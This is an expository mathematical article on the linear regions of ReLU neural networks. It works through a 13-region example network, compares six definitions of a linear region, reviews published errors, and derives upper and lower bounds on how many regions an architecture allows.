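# Listing every linear region of a ReLU network, and what the list tells you

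## How a ReLU network breaks into linear pieces

A ReLU network is a neural network whose only nonlinear step is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. All its other steps are additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, so the function it computes is piecewise linear. The input space, the set of all possible inputs, divides into finitely many regions, and on each region the output follows a single affine formula (a linear function plus a constant, such as 2x − y + 3). Anyone who knows the network's fixed numbers can in principle list all the regions with their formulas and so get the exact output for every input. The list can fit in a 13-row table for a network with four neurons, but may be too long to be practical for a big network.

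### Neurons, layers and a small example

A neuron receives some numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies the ReLU to the sum. The neuron is on if the sum is positive and off otherwise. Neurons that share the same inputs form a layer, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers before the final one are the hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs fit a set of examples. After training, the weights and biases stay fixed and only the input varies.

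In symbols, layer k has a weight matrix Wₖ, with one row per neuron, and a bias vector bₖ. It turns the previous layer's output aₖ₋₁ into

aₖ = max(0, Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where the maximum applies to each entry separately. The ReLU is what makes this more than an elaborate way to write a linear function. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, a survey of the field, note that without a nonlinear step the whole stack would collapse into one affine map, however many layers it had.

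Here is a network small enough to take apart by hand. It has two inputs, x and y, three hidden neurons and one output neuron:

- h1 = max(0, x)
- h2 = max(0, y)
- h3 = max(0, x + y − 1)
- f = max(0, h1 + h2 − 2·h3 − 1/2)

W₁ has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and b₁ is (0, 0, −1). W₂ is the single row (1, 1, −2), and b₂ is −1/2. This network applies a ReLU to its output, which many networks don't, so four neurons can switch on or off. For the input (0.4, 0.3), the hidden outputs are 0.4, 0.3 and 0, and f is 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The input's activation pattern, which records whether each neuron is on or off, is on, on, off, on, or 1101 for short.

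### From a pattern to a formula

For all inputs with the same pattern, each ReLU multiplies its neuron's sum by the same number, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The ReLU step of layer k is therefore multiplication by a diagonal matrix Dₖ with these 1s and 0s on its diagonal. Apart from the constants, a three-layer network then multiplies its input by D₃W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁, which is a single matrix.

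Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, carry this out layer by layer, which also keeps track of the constants. Write v for the input vector, and start with A₀ equal to the identity matrix and c₀ equal to zero. For each layer in turn, compute

- before the ReLU: Gₖ = WₖAₖ₋₁ and gₖ = Wₖcₖ₋₁ + bₖ
- after the ReLU: Aₖ = DₖGₖ and cₖ = Dₖgₖ

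The sums inside layer k are the entries of Gₖv + gₖ, and the outputs of that layer are Aₖv + cₖ. At the last layer, Aₖv + cₖ is the affine map that belongs to the pattern. (If the last layer has no ReLU, its D is the identity.)

The same quantities determine where the pattern holds. Each neuron contributes one inequality: its entry of Gₖv + gₖ must be greater than 0 if the pattern has it on, and at most 0 if the pattern has it off. Together, the inequalities hold exactly where the pattern does, even though the formula for a deeper neuron assumes the states of the earlier ones. The first-layer sums do not depend on the pattern, so the first-layer inequalities hold exactly where the first-layer neurons are in the required states. Wherever they hold, the second-layer formulas give the true sums, and the same argument applies to each later layer.

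The inputs that share an activation pattern are therefore the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, one per neuron, so they form a polyhedron. The polyhedron may be unbounded, but it is convex, meaning that the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it. It is called an activation region, which is the most concrete of several competing definitions of a "linear region".

Take the pattern 1101 in the small network. The first-layer sums are x, y and x + y − 1, so the states on, on, off require

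x > 0, y > 0 and x + y − 1 ≤ 0.

D₁ has the diagonal (1, 1, 0). Multiplying W₁ by it wipes out the third row, so A₁ has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), and c₁ is zero. Then G₂ = W₂A₁ = (1, 1) and g₂ = −1/2. The output neuron's sum is x + y − 1/2, and since the pattern has this neuron on, the last inequality is

x + y − 1/2 > 0.

The region is the strip of the positive quadrant with x + y between 1/2 and 1, a trapezoid with corners at (1/2, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1/2). The function is f = x + y − 1/2 everywhere in the region. The input (0.4, 0.3) lies inside, and the formula gives 0.2 again.

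### Boundaries that bend

A first-layer neuron switches on or off where its sum is zero. These points form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. The three hidden neurons in the example switch at the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1. Three neurons have 8 on/off combinations, but these lines cut the plane into only 7 pieces because no point satisfies x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 and x + y > 1 at once.

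The output neuron's boundary, by contrast, can bend. Its sum is affine within each of the 7 pieces, so any boundary there is straight, but the formula changes from piece to piece. In the piece just worked out, the boundary is the segment x + y = 1/2, which meets the line y = 0 at (1/2, 0). Below that line h2 is off, so y drops out of the sum and the boundary continues straight down along x = 1/2. Such a boundary is usually called a bent hyperplane. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* that it can bend only where it meets the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, except for a vanishingly small set of weight values.

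"Bent hyperplane" suggests one connected sheet with creases in it, and that picture can mislead. The output neuron's boundary in the example has two separate parts:

- One part comes up the line x = 1/2 from below, turns at (1/2, 0), follows x + y = 1/2 to (0, 1/2), and leaves to the left along y = 1/2.
- The other comes in from the lower right along x + 2y = 3/2, turns at (3/2, 0), follows x + y = 3/2 to (0, 3/2), and leaves to the upper left along 2x + y = 3/2.

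They never meet, since x + y is at most 1/2 on one and at least 3/2 on the other. The weight of −2 on h3 causes this separation. As you move diagonally up and to the right from the origin, the output neuron's sum rises until x + y reaches 1, where h3 turns on, and then falls. The neuron is therefore on in a band around the line x + y = 1 and off on both sides of the band.

This can happen in other networks too. *Neural Network Approximation* (DeVore, Hanin and Petrova, 2020) notes that the bent hyperplane of a second-layer neuron may have several connected components. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) shows a network with the same layout, three neurons and then one, in which the last boundary is a closed ring of six segments around the middle piece. That network also has 13 regions.

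In some networks, a boundary "hyperplane" fills a whole area instead of being thin. Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) describe such networks in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*. The example would be one of them if its last bias were 0 instead of −1/2, because the output neuron's sum would then be exactly zero on the entire quadrant x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0. This requires exact equalities among the weights and biases, but it can easily happen in a network written by hand with round numbers.

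### The full table

The output neuron's boundary crosses six of the seven pieces and cuts each in two. It misses the quadrant x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0, where the sum is always −1/2. This gives 6 × 2 + 1 = 13 activation regions. The pattern column gives the states of h1, h2, h3 and f in that order.

| Pattern | Where it holds | Output f |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 0 < x ≤ 1/2, y ≤ 0 | 0 |
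| 1001 | x > 1/2, y ≤ 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x − 1/2 |
| 0100 | x ≤ 0, 0 < y ≤ 1/2 | 0 |
| 0101 | x ≤ 0, y > 1/2, x + y ≤ 1 | y − 1/2 |
| 1100 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1/2 | 0 |
| 1101 | x > 0, y > 0, 1/2 < x + y ≤ 1 | x + y − 1/2 |
| 1111 | x > 0, y > 0, 1 < x + y < 3/2 | 3/2 − x − y |
| 1110 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≥ 3/2 | 0 |
| 1011 | y ≤ 0, x + y > 1, x + 2y < 3/2 | 3/2 − x − 2y |
| 1010 | y ≤ 0, x + 2y ≥ 3/2 | 0 |
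| 0111 | x ≤ 0, x + y > 1, 2x + y < 3/2 | 3/2 − 2x − y |
| 0110 | x ≤ 0, 2x + y ≥ 3/2 | 0 |

Four neurons allow 16 patterns, but three (0001, 0010 and 0011) are missing from the table because no point satisfies their inequalities. Each remaining pattern gives four inequalities, and the table omits those that follow from the rest. For 1010, the conditions y ≤ 0 and x + 2y ≥ 3/2 imply x > 0 and x + y > 1. Such redundancy is common. In an example from Stargalla and colleagues, six neurons give six inequalities, but only x > 0 and y > x are needed.

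Every point of the plane satisfies the conditions of exactly one row of the table, and that row's formula gives the network's exact output there. Ten of the regions are unbounded, which lets a finite table cover the infinite plane. A point on a wall between two regions belongs to only one row because a sum of exactly zero counts as off. The formulas on the two sides agree there anyway, because the function is continuous. At (1/2, 1/2), for example, both x + y − 1/2 and 3/2 − x − y equal 1/2.

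The table completely describes what the network computes, but it does not determine the weights. For example, you could replace h1 with max(0, 2x) and halve its weight in the output neuron without changing any entry. Whether such a description also counts as an explanation of the network is a separate question.

### Which networks have such a list

The same argument works for any activation function whose graph consists of straight pieces. For a leaky ReLU, which outputs εz for negative z with a small fixed slope ε, the diagonal matrix has ε where it had 0. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023), which presents a method for computing exact regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space, gives the product formula in this general form, with the activation function's slopes on the diagonal. An activation function with three straight pieces needs a pattern with three symbols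 instead of two. Hanin and Rolnick prove that the regions remain convex for any piecewise-linear activation.

Max-pooling, common in image networks, replaces a group of numbers with the largest. The pattern then has to record which number was largest, and the inequalities require that number to be at least as large as each of the others. Convolutions, which apply the same few weights at every position of an image, need no new method, since a convolution can be written as multiplication by an ordinary matrix whose entries obey certain constraints, as Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) do in *Mad Max*. Skip connections carry a layer's output past the next layer and add it back in later. Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, handle them by adding the extra terms to the layer-by-layer formulas. If the small network had a skip connection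 that added x to its final output, each formula in the table would gain an x and the boundaries would stay where they are.

Image classifiers often end in a softmax, which turns a vector of scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Softmax is not piecewise linear, but this matters little at the end of a network, because the list still describes the scores exactly and softmax preserves their order.

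Softmax inside a network makes its linear regions much harder to list, and this problem arises in language models. Transformers, the standard design for these models, use softmax in their attention layers to decide how much each position in the text draws on every other. Su and Liu (2026), in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*, point out that softmax attention is smooth, so the usual methods of counting regions do not apply directly. They do count regions for a limiting case in which each attention head picks a single position, but that count describes an idealised version of the network, not the network itself.

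Language models have also moved away from activation functions made of straight pieces. According to *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026), the original transformer used ReLU, while BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 used GELU, a smooth curve that resembles ReLU but has no straight pieces. Most published designs now use SwiGLU; *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users. SwiGLU multiplies one linear function of its input by a smoothed ReLU of another. Even with a true ReLU, the product would be quadratic wherever the ReLU was on. Squared ReLU, which *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts from the Nemotron-3 architecture, switches on and off like a ReLU, but is a parabola when on. For language models, Huchette and colleagues' description of ReLU as the most commonly used activation function is out of date.

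Recent models show no sign of returning to piecewise linear designs. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters that combines softmax attention with SwiGLU and rescales its internal vectors by their own size. None of these three operations is piecewise linear. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that uses ReLUs in a component that selects which stretches of earlier text to attend to, but softmax attention follows right after.

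One can still extract a linear map from such a model at a chosen input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by freezing the smooth factors at their values for that input. The resulting map reproduces the model's output there, but in general it does not stay valid on any region around the input, however small. It therefore differs from a row of the table, whose formula holds throughout a polyhedron.

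## Deciding what counts as one region

Seven of the 13 rows in the table have the same formula, f = 0. They count as seven regions, two or one, depending on what "linear region" means, and researchers disagree about that. Stargalla and colleagues sorted 20 papers by how they define the term and found six definitions in common use. Eleven of the papers use more than one definition.

### The six definitions

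1. Activation regions are the sets of inputs that share an activation pattern, like the 13 rows of the table.
2. Proper activation regions are the activation regions that are full-dimensional, which in the plane means that they have an area. Lines and points drop out.
3. Convex regions come from dividing the input space into convex polyhedra that meet along whole faces, with one affine formula on each. Many divisions will do, and the number of convex regions is the smallest number of full-dimensional polyhedra that any of them has.
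4. Open connected regions are the largest connected sets, without their boundaries, on which the function is affine.
5. Closed connected regions are the largest connected sets, boundaries included, on which the function is affine. Only full-dimensional ones count.
6. Affine regions are the largest full-dimensional sets on which the function is affine, connected or not. There is one for each distinct formula.

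We call the six counts R1 to R6, in this order. R1 and R2 depend on the network's weights, while R3 to R6 depend only on the function the network computes. Two networks with the same output for every input therefore have the same values of R3 to R6.

For every network, R6 ≤ R5 ≤ R4 ≤ R3 ≤ R2 ≤ R1. R2 is R1 without the regions that are only lines or points. R3 is the minimum over a set of possible divisions, and the proper activation regions with their boundaries added are one of them, so R3 can't exceed R2. An open connected region may need several convex pieces to fill it, but no convex piece can overlap two open connected regions, so R4 can't exceed R3. Two open connected regions with the same formula may touch, and they can then become one when boundaries are included, so R5 can be smaller than R4. An affine region includes all inputs with the same formula, however far apart they are,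 so R6 can't exceed R5.

### Two networks counted six ways

Stargalla and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a network that computes max(−y, min(0, −x)). This function is 0 where x ≤ 0 and y ≥ 0, −x where 0 ≤ x ≤ y, and −y everywhere else.

The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. The first-layer neurons are on where x > 0, y > 0 and y < 0, respectively, and the second-layer neurons are on where y > max(0, x), y > 0 and y < 0. Pairing a neuron for y > 0 with one for y < 0 is a standard way to carry a signed number through a ReLU. But both neurons are off when y is exactly 0, so the horizontal axis has two activation patterns of its own, one for x ≤ 0 and one for x > 0. These two regions have no area, so the network has 7 activation regions but only 5 proper ones.

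Three of the five have the formula −y, and together they form one connected piece that fills everything below the graph of max(0, x). This leaves 3 open connected regions. The piece is not convex, because its angle at the origin is greater than 180°, so a division into convex polyhedra has to cut it in two, which gives 4 convex regions. The cut can go straight down from the origin or in many other directions, so the convex regions are not uniquely determined, although their number is.

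The network with 13 regions behaves differently. All its activation regions have an area, so R1 and R2 are both 13. Then the zero rows merge:

- 0000, 1000, 0100 and 1100 join into the set where x ≤ 1/2, y ≤ 1/2 and x + y ≤ 1/2.
- 1110, 1010 and 0110 join into the set where x + y ≥ 3/2, x + 2y ≥ 3/2 and 2x + y ≥ 3/2.

Each of these sets is an intersection of three half-planes, so it is convex. The other six rows have six different formulas, so none of them can merge with another region. There are therefore 8 regions, whether regions must be convex or only connected.

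The band where f is positive separates the two zero sets, so adding boundaries does not join them. They count as one region only if a region can be disconnected, so R6 is 7.

| Definition | Depends on | max(−y, min(0, −x)) | Network with 13 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation regions (R1) | weights | 7 | 13 |
| Proper activation regions (R2) | weights | 5 | 13 |
| Convex regions (R3) | function | 4 | 8 |
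| Open connected regions (R4) | function | 3 | 8 |
| Closed connected regions (R5) | function | 3 | 8 |
| Affine regions (R6) | function | 3 | 7 |

### How far apart the counts can be

In the 13-row network, activation regions merged only where the output neuron, the only neuron in the last layer, was off. Hanin and Rolnick prove that this is the normal case. For almost all weight values, if two activation patterns each have at least one neuron on in every layer, the function has different slopes on their two regions. The three −y regions in the other network are an exception, and they merged because weights of exactly 1 and −1 cancel. Hanin and Rolnick conclude that the number of linear regions, by which they mean open connected ones, is usually very close to the number of activation regions.

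Narrow networks can have far fewer linear regions than activation regions. In *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, Wang counted both in thousands of small networks with random weights. A neuron fed by n other ReLU neurons can never turn on if all n weights and the bias are negative. If each weight and bias is equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, or one in eight for n = 2. If every neuron in a layer is dead, the network's output is constant, so it has only one linear region. Wang often found this in networks with five layers of two neurons, however many activation regions there were.

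The function-based counts can also differ, but the number of formulas limits the number of regions. *Bounds on the Number of Pieces in Continuous Piecewise Affine Functions* (Zanotti, 2025) shows that a function with n distinct formulas on d-dimensional inputs has at most on the order of nᵈ⁺¹ open connected regions. The graph of each formula is a flat sheet in d + 1 dimensions. The n sheets cut one another into at most about nᵈ⁺¹ flat pieces, and the graph of the function consists of some of those pieces. Zanotti also constructs functions that come close to this limit, so for two inputs R4 can grow almost as fast as the cube of R6.

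### Errors from mixing definitions

Including or leaving out the boundary looks like a technicality, yet it has caused most of the published mistakes. Zanotti's example is the function

min(y, max(−1, −x), max(3 − 2x, −x)).

The last two terms depend only on x, and their minimum is a zigzag. It follows −x up to x = 1, stays at −1 up to x = 2, falls along 3 − 2x up to x = 3, and follows −x again from there. Above the zigzag the function equals the zigzag, and below it the function equals y. This gives five open connected regions, two of which have the formula −x. The zigzag's two −x stretches lie on the line y = −x, which runs below the zigzag between x = 1 and x = 3. The function there is y, which equals −x on this line. So the segment from (1, −1) to (3, −3) joins the two −x regions into a single closed connected region, leaving only four closed connected regions in total.

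A lemma in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions* (Chen, Garudadri and Rao, 2022) stated that two closed connected regions can meet only along their boundaries. Zanotti pointed out that this is false, since the segment lies in the interior of one region and belongs to another. The statement does hold for open connected regions with their boundaries added. The 13-row network is also a counterexample. The formula x − 1/2 belongs to row 1001, but f also equals x − 1/2 along a thin tail that starts at (1, 0), crosses region 1111 to (1/2, 1), and then runs up the line x = 1/2 forever.

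Wang's algorithm has the same problem. It first lists the activation regions and then merges those that touch and have the same formula. Wang defines a linear region as a maximal connected set on which the function is linear, and says that each one is a union of activation regions. Stargalla and colleagues show that this claim is false for closed connected regions, because a tail or a linking segment can cut through the middle of an activation region. On Zanotti's function, the merging step leaves the two −x parts separate and finds five regions, while Wang's definition gives four.

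The step does not give the open connected regions either. The function max(0, x) + max(0, −y) − max(0, x − y) is zero on the quadrant x ≤ 0, y ≥ 0 and on the opposite quadrant. These quadrants are separate open connected regions, but Wang's step merges them because they touch at the origin. Stargalla and colleagues repair the algorithm by merging two proper activation regions only if they have the same formula and share a wall of dimension d − 1, which in the plane is a stretch of line. Linear programs can check this quickly for each pair, and the result is exactly the open connected regions.

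Lezeau, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Tropical Geometry Framework for Neural Networks*, originally used a definition that matched neither the open nor the closed version. They also estimated the number of regions by sampling points, counting two regions when two points had the same slope but their midpoint had a different one. That works only if regions are convex. In the network for max(−y, min(0, −x)), the points (−2, −0.2) and (1, 0.8) lie in the same −y region, but their midpoint (−0.5, 0.3) lies in the zero region, so this method would count the −y region twice. They now define a linear region as the closure of a connected open set, so two cones with the same formula that meet at a single point count as two regions.

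Other papers contain smaller errors. Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam published an upper bound and a counting program in 2018. According to Stargalla and colleagues, the bound covers proper activation regions, while the program counts all activation regions, including those without area. Zanotti claimed that a smallest possible set of open connected pieces always consists of maximal ones. A function with a single formula on the whole plane disproves this, because the plane with one point removed is an open connected piece that covers the plane once its boundary is added, but it is not maximal.

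Stargalla and colleagues also had to correct their own paper. The first version listed 8 activation regions and 6 proper ones for max(−y, min(0, −x)), because it included a pattern that no input produces. It also did not require closed connected regions and affine regions to be full-dimensional. Without that condition, the function |x| has infinitely many affine regions. For example, the points −1 and 1 form one, because |x| equals 1 at both and no larger set containing them follows a single affine formula. The points −2 and 2 form another, and so on.

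### Which definition to use

Stargalla and colleagues recommend that authors say which definition they use and why, but they don't favour a particular one. For an algorithm that lists regions, activation regions are usually the right unit, because you can work out a region's inequalities and its formula from the activation pattern alone. You can normally leave out activation regions without area, since the formulas of the neighbouring regions already give the function's values there. You can leave merging until the list is complete, then use the repaired form of Wang's step to turn the list into open connected regions.

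Activation regions are a poor choice for comparing two networks, because their number also depends on neuron switches that don't affect the output. Suppose you add a fourth hidden neuron, max(0, x − y), to the 13-row network and give it weight 0 in the output neuron. The function stays the same, but the line x = y cuts five of the regions in two, so the network now has 18 activation regions. R3 to R6 are still 8, 8, 8 and 7. To compare what two networks compute, you should use one of the function-based definitions, although none of the six counts is easy to compute in general.

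Open connected regions are the safest default because the network's function determines them uniquely and they have no tails. Convex regions suit methods that need convex pieces, such as the constructions that Chen and colleagues use to turn a piecewise-linear function back into a network. The number of neurons these constructions need grows at most with the square of the number of convex pieces. If you know only the number k of distinct formulas, their general bound on the number of neurons grows like k · k!, so confusing the two counts can greatly change the bound.

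The number of distinct formulas and the number of convex pieces can each stay the same when a function becomes more or less complicated. In *Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* (2025), Zanotti gives a function with 7 distinct formulas that needs 8 connected pieces or 10 convex ones. Its outer region is connected but not convex. Giving three convex parts of that region different formulas would make the function more complicated and raise the number of connected pieces to 10, but the number of convex pieces would stay at 10. Removing the small triangle in the middle would make the function simpler and lower the number of connected pieces to 7, but the function would still have 7 formulas.

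## The largest number of regions an architecture allows

A network's layer sizes limit how many regions it can have, whatever its weights. The upper bounds below hold for activation regions that have an area (R2 in the previous section), so they also hold for R3 to R6.

### One layer

Each neuron in a single layer contributes one hyperplane. Let S(n, d) be the largest number of regions that n hyperplanes can cut d-dimensional space into.

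To find it, add the hyperplanes one at a time. Suppose n − 1 of them are in place. The new one is itself a flat space of dimension d − 1, and the old ones cut it into at most S(n − 1, d − 1) pieces. Each piece runs through a different existing region and splits it in two, while the regions that the new hyperplane misses stay whole. Therefore

S(n, d) = S(n − 1, d) + S(n − 1, d − 1).

In the plane, the nth line crosses the earlier lines in at most n − 1 points. These points divide it into at most n pieces, so it adds at most n regions. The maximum number of regions for zero to five lines is therefore 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and 16. The three first-layer lines of the 13-region network reach the maximum of 7.

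Binomial coefficients follow the same rule, C(n, i) = C(n − 1, i) + C(n − 1, i − 1). Summing over i from 0 to d, and noting that no hyperplanes leave one region, gives

S(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

Hyperplanes reach this number when they are in general position, which in the plane means that no two lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Papers on neural networks usually credit the formula to Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 work. Hinz (2021), in *Using activation histograms to bound the number of affine regions*, reports that Zaslavsky himself instead credits Ludwig Schläfli, who found it in the early 1850s.

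For 16 neurons and four inputs, the sum is 1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820 = 2,517. A fifth input adds C(16, 5) = 4,368, for a total of 6,885. Both numbers are far below the 2¹⁶ = 65,536 conceivable activation patterns, which can all occur only if there are at least as many inputs as neurons. If there are many more neurons than inputs, S(n, d) is roughly nᵈ/d!, so doubling the neurons multiplies the count by about 2ᵈ.

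### Why depth multiplies regions

The tent function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. On that interval, two neurons are enough to compute it:

T(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2).

A second copy of this network can take T(x) as its input. The subtraction needs no extra neuron, because the next layer's weights can include it. T(x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes from 1/2 to 1. So T(T(x)) has a complete tent over each half, which makes four pieces. The second layer's neuron max(0, 4T(x) − 2) switches wherever T(x) = 1/2, so this one neuron produces two creases, at x = 1/4 and x = 3/4.

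Each further copy doubles the number of pieces, so k copies give 2ᵏ pieces between 0 and 1 from 2k neurons. A single layer of 2k neurons gives at most 2k + 1 pieces. With 20 neurons, the stacked copies give 1,024 pieces and a single layer gives at most 21. A single layer would need 1,023 neurons to give 1,024 pieces.

### The folding construction

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) extends this idea to wider layers and more inputs. With p neurons, a layer can fold the interval from 0 to 1 into p parts instead of two. *A Lower Bound for the Number of Linear Regions* (Nakahara, Koba and Matsushima, 2025) gives the weights. The neurons are max(0, px) and max(0, 2px − 2i) for i = 1, …, p − 1, and the next layer adds them with alternating signs. The sum goes up and down between 0 and 1, covering the whole interval once on each part,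 and for p = 2 it is the tent. (The main text of the 2014 paper misprints the weights, which puts the creases at half the intended spacing, but its appendix has the correct ones.) The parts can also differ in length, as in a four-neuron version by Huchette and colleagues with creases at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.9.

For d inputs, split the n neurons of each layer into d groups of p = ⌊n/d⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and let each group fold one coordinate. The layer then maps pᵈ small cubes onto the same unit cube. It works like folding a sheet of paper into a stack and cutting the stack, since every cut appears in every sheet. The last layer does the cutting, with n hyperplanes in general position. For L layers of n neurons each, with n ≥ d, the construction gives at least

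⌊n/d⌋ᵈ⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾ · S(n, d)

regions. Neighbouring pieces have different formulas, so this is a lower bound on the maximum for open connected regions too.

With four inputs, one layer of 64 neurons has at most 679,121 regions. If the same neurons are arranged in four layers of 16, each of the first three layers can fold its input so that the regions made by later layers are copied 4⁴ = 256 times. The last layer can make 2,517 regions, so the network can have 256³ × 2,517, or about 42 billion.

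*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) improves the construction by using a piece that folding wastes. When x is negative, all the folding neurons are off, so the layer sends the whole negative half-line to a single point and later layers can't cut it. The improved version gets n + 1 useful pieces from n neurons when n is at least 3. For one input, this construction reaches the maximum, which is exactly (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)…(n_L + 1), where nₖ is the number of neurons in layer k. For d inputs and layers of at least 3d neurons, ⌊n/d⌋ becomes ⌊n/d⌋ + 1 in the lower bound. In the example, 256 becomes 5⁴ = 625, and the total rises to about 614 billion.

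Arora and colleagues (2018) published a different lower bound. Its construction has a wide first layer of 2m neurons and applies a one-dimensional fold in each later layer, all of width w. This gives 2 · S(m − 1, d − 1) · wᴸ⁻¹ regions, which Serra and colleagues improve by replacing w with w + 1. For four layers of 16 neurons and four inputs, the original version gives only 524,288 regions. Its advantage is that the later layers can be as narrow as two neurons, while folding every coordinate takes at least 2d neurons per layer.

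### Upper bounds for deep networks

The simplest upper bound for N neurons is 2ᴺ, one region for each conceivable pattern. For 64 neurons this is about 18 quintillion.

Applying the one-layer count to each layer in turn gives a better bound. The boundaries of layer k's nₖ neurons are straight within each region formed by the earlier layers, so they cut that region into at most S(nₖ, d) parts. The total number of regions is therefore at most the product of S(nₖ, d) over all layers.

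A narrow layer reduces the total further. If a layer has only one neuron, all later layers receive a single number, so within each region their boundaries are parallel. They can't cut the region into more parts than points cut a line. In general, the input to layer k varies in at most

dₖ = min(d, n₁, …, nₖ₋₁)

independent directions, with d₁ = d. Hyperplanes that depend on only dₖ directions make no more regions than they would in dₖ-dimensional space. The bound becomes

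S(n₁, d₁) · S(n₂, d₂) · … · S(n_L, d_L),

which Serra and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Montúfar. For four layers of 16 neurons and four inputs, this is 2,517⁴, or about 40 trillion. The true maximum lies between 614 billion and 40 trillion. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, the upper and lower bounds both grow like nᴸᵈ as the layers get wider.

Serra and colleagues tighten the product bound by using the fact that a neuron outputs zero when it is off. If only s neurons of a layer are on in some region, the layer's output varies there in at most s directions, and later layers can't recover the lost ones. This limits how many parts later layers can cut the region into. A layer of n neurons has only C(n, j) patterns with exactly j neurons off, so at most that many regions can have n − j neurons on. The bound assumes the worst case, in which regions take the patterns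 with the most neurons on first.

This gives a recursive bound. Let M(k, r) bound the number of parts into which layers k to L can cut a region where the input to layer k varies in r directions. Then

M(k, r) = sum of C(nₖ, j) · M(k + 1, min(r, nₖ − j)) for j from 0 to min(nₖ, r),

with M(L + 1, r) = 1, and the bound for the whole network is M(1, d).

The table compares one layer of 16 neurons with two layers of 8. The lower bounds for five or more inputs are those for four, which still hold because a network can give the extra inputs zero weight.

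| Inputs | One layer of 16, exact maximum | Two layers of 8, at least | Two layers of 8, product bound | Two layers of 8, Serra and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| 2 | 137 | 925 | 1,369 | 1,369 |
| 4 | 2,517 | 2,608 | 26,569 | 26,569 |
| 5 | 6,885 | 2,608 | 47,961 | 36,985 |
| 8 | 39,203 | 2,608 | 65,536 | 39,203 |
| 16 | 65,536 | 2,608 | 65,536 | 39,203 |

With up to four inputs, two layers can have more regions than one. With five, these bounds don't show whether they can. From eight inputs on, two layers can't have more, and from nine on their maximum is always smaller than that of one layer. Serra and colleagues prove more generally that if there are at least as many inputs as neurons in total, a single layer has a larger maximum than any division of the same neurons into equal layers. The usual claim that depth gives exponentially more regions therefore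 applies to networks with few inputs relative to their size, and even a small greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs.

*A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (Hinz and van de Geer, 2018) refines this idea by passing counts of regions from layer to layer, grouped by the dimension of each region's output. Hinz later tightens the worst-case counts for each layer. For a deep network with at least six inputs and six neurons in each layer, the product bound grows by a factor of 64 per layer. The 2018 method reduces this factor to 42, and Hinz's later version reduces it to 38, or to 35 if a conjecture about lines in the plane is true.

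### The 13-region network against its bounds

A single layer of four neurons with two inputs makes at most S(4, 2) = 11 regions. The worked network, which has a layer of three neurons followed by a layer of one, has 13. The product bound for its architecture is S(3, 2) · S(1, 2) = 7 × 2 = 14, and Serra and colleagues' bound is also 14.

No choice of weights gives 14 regions, which would require the output neuron's boundary to cut all seven pieces made by the first layer. The boundary cannot cut a piece where h1, h2 and h3 are all off, such as the quadrant it misses in the worked network. The only way to avoid having such a piece is for all three neurons to be on in the middle triangle. Only one neuron is then on in each of the three pieces beyond the triangle's corners, and its value grows as you move away from the corner. If the boundary cuts one of these pieces, the output neuron's sum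 reaches zero there, so at the corner the sum still has the same sign as the output neuron's bias. If the boundary cuts all three, the sum has that sign at all three corners. Because the sum is affine on the triangle, it has that sign throughout, and the boundary misses the triangle. The boundary can therefore cut at most six of the seven pieces, so the maximum for this architecture is 13. The network by Gaines and Bi with a ring-shaped boundary also reaches 13, with the triangle as the uncut piece.

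Hinz describes the same problem with one input. The three neurons max(0, 1 − x), max(0, x) and max(0, x − 2) cut the line into four pieces, and no later neuron can cut all four. Bounds that multiply worst cases don't account for this, because they are calculated as if every region could be cut as much as possible at the same time. With one input, choosing different neurons avoids the problem, which is why Serra and colleagues' exact formula holds in that case.

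The order of the layers also matters. For four neurons in two layers, Serra and colleagues' bound is 14 regions with three neurons in the first layer and one in the second, 11 with two in each, and 5 with one in the first and three in the second. They call this the bottleneck effect. It occurs because later layers cannot recover directions lost in an early layer. Huchette and colleagues report that skip connections prevent it by carrying those directions past the narrow layer.

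### Other architectures and recent bounds

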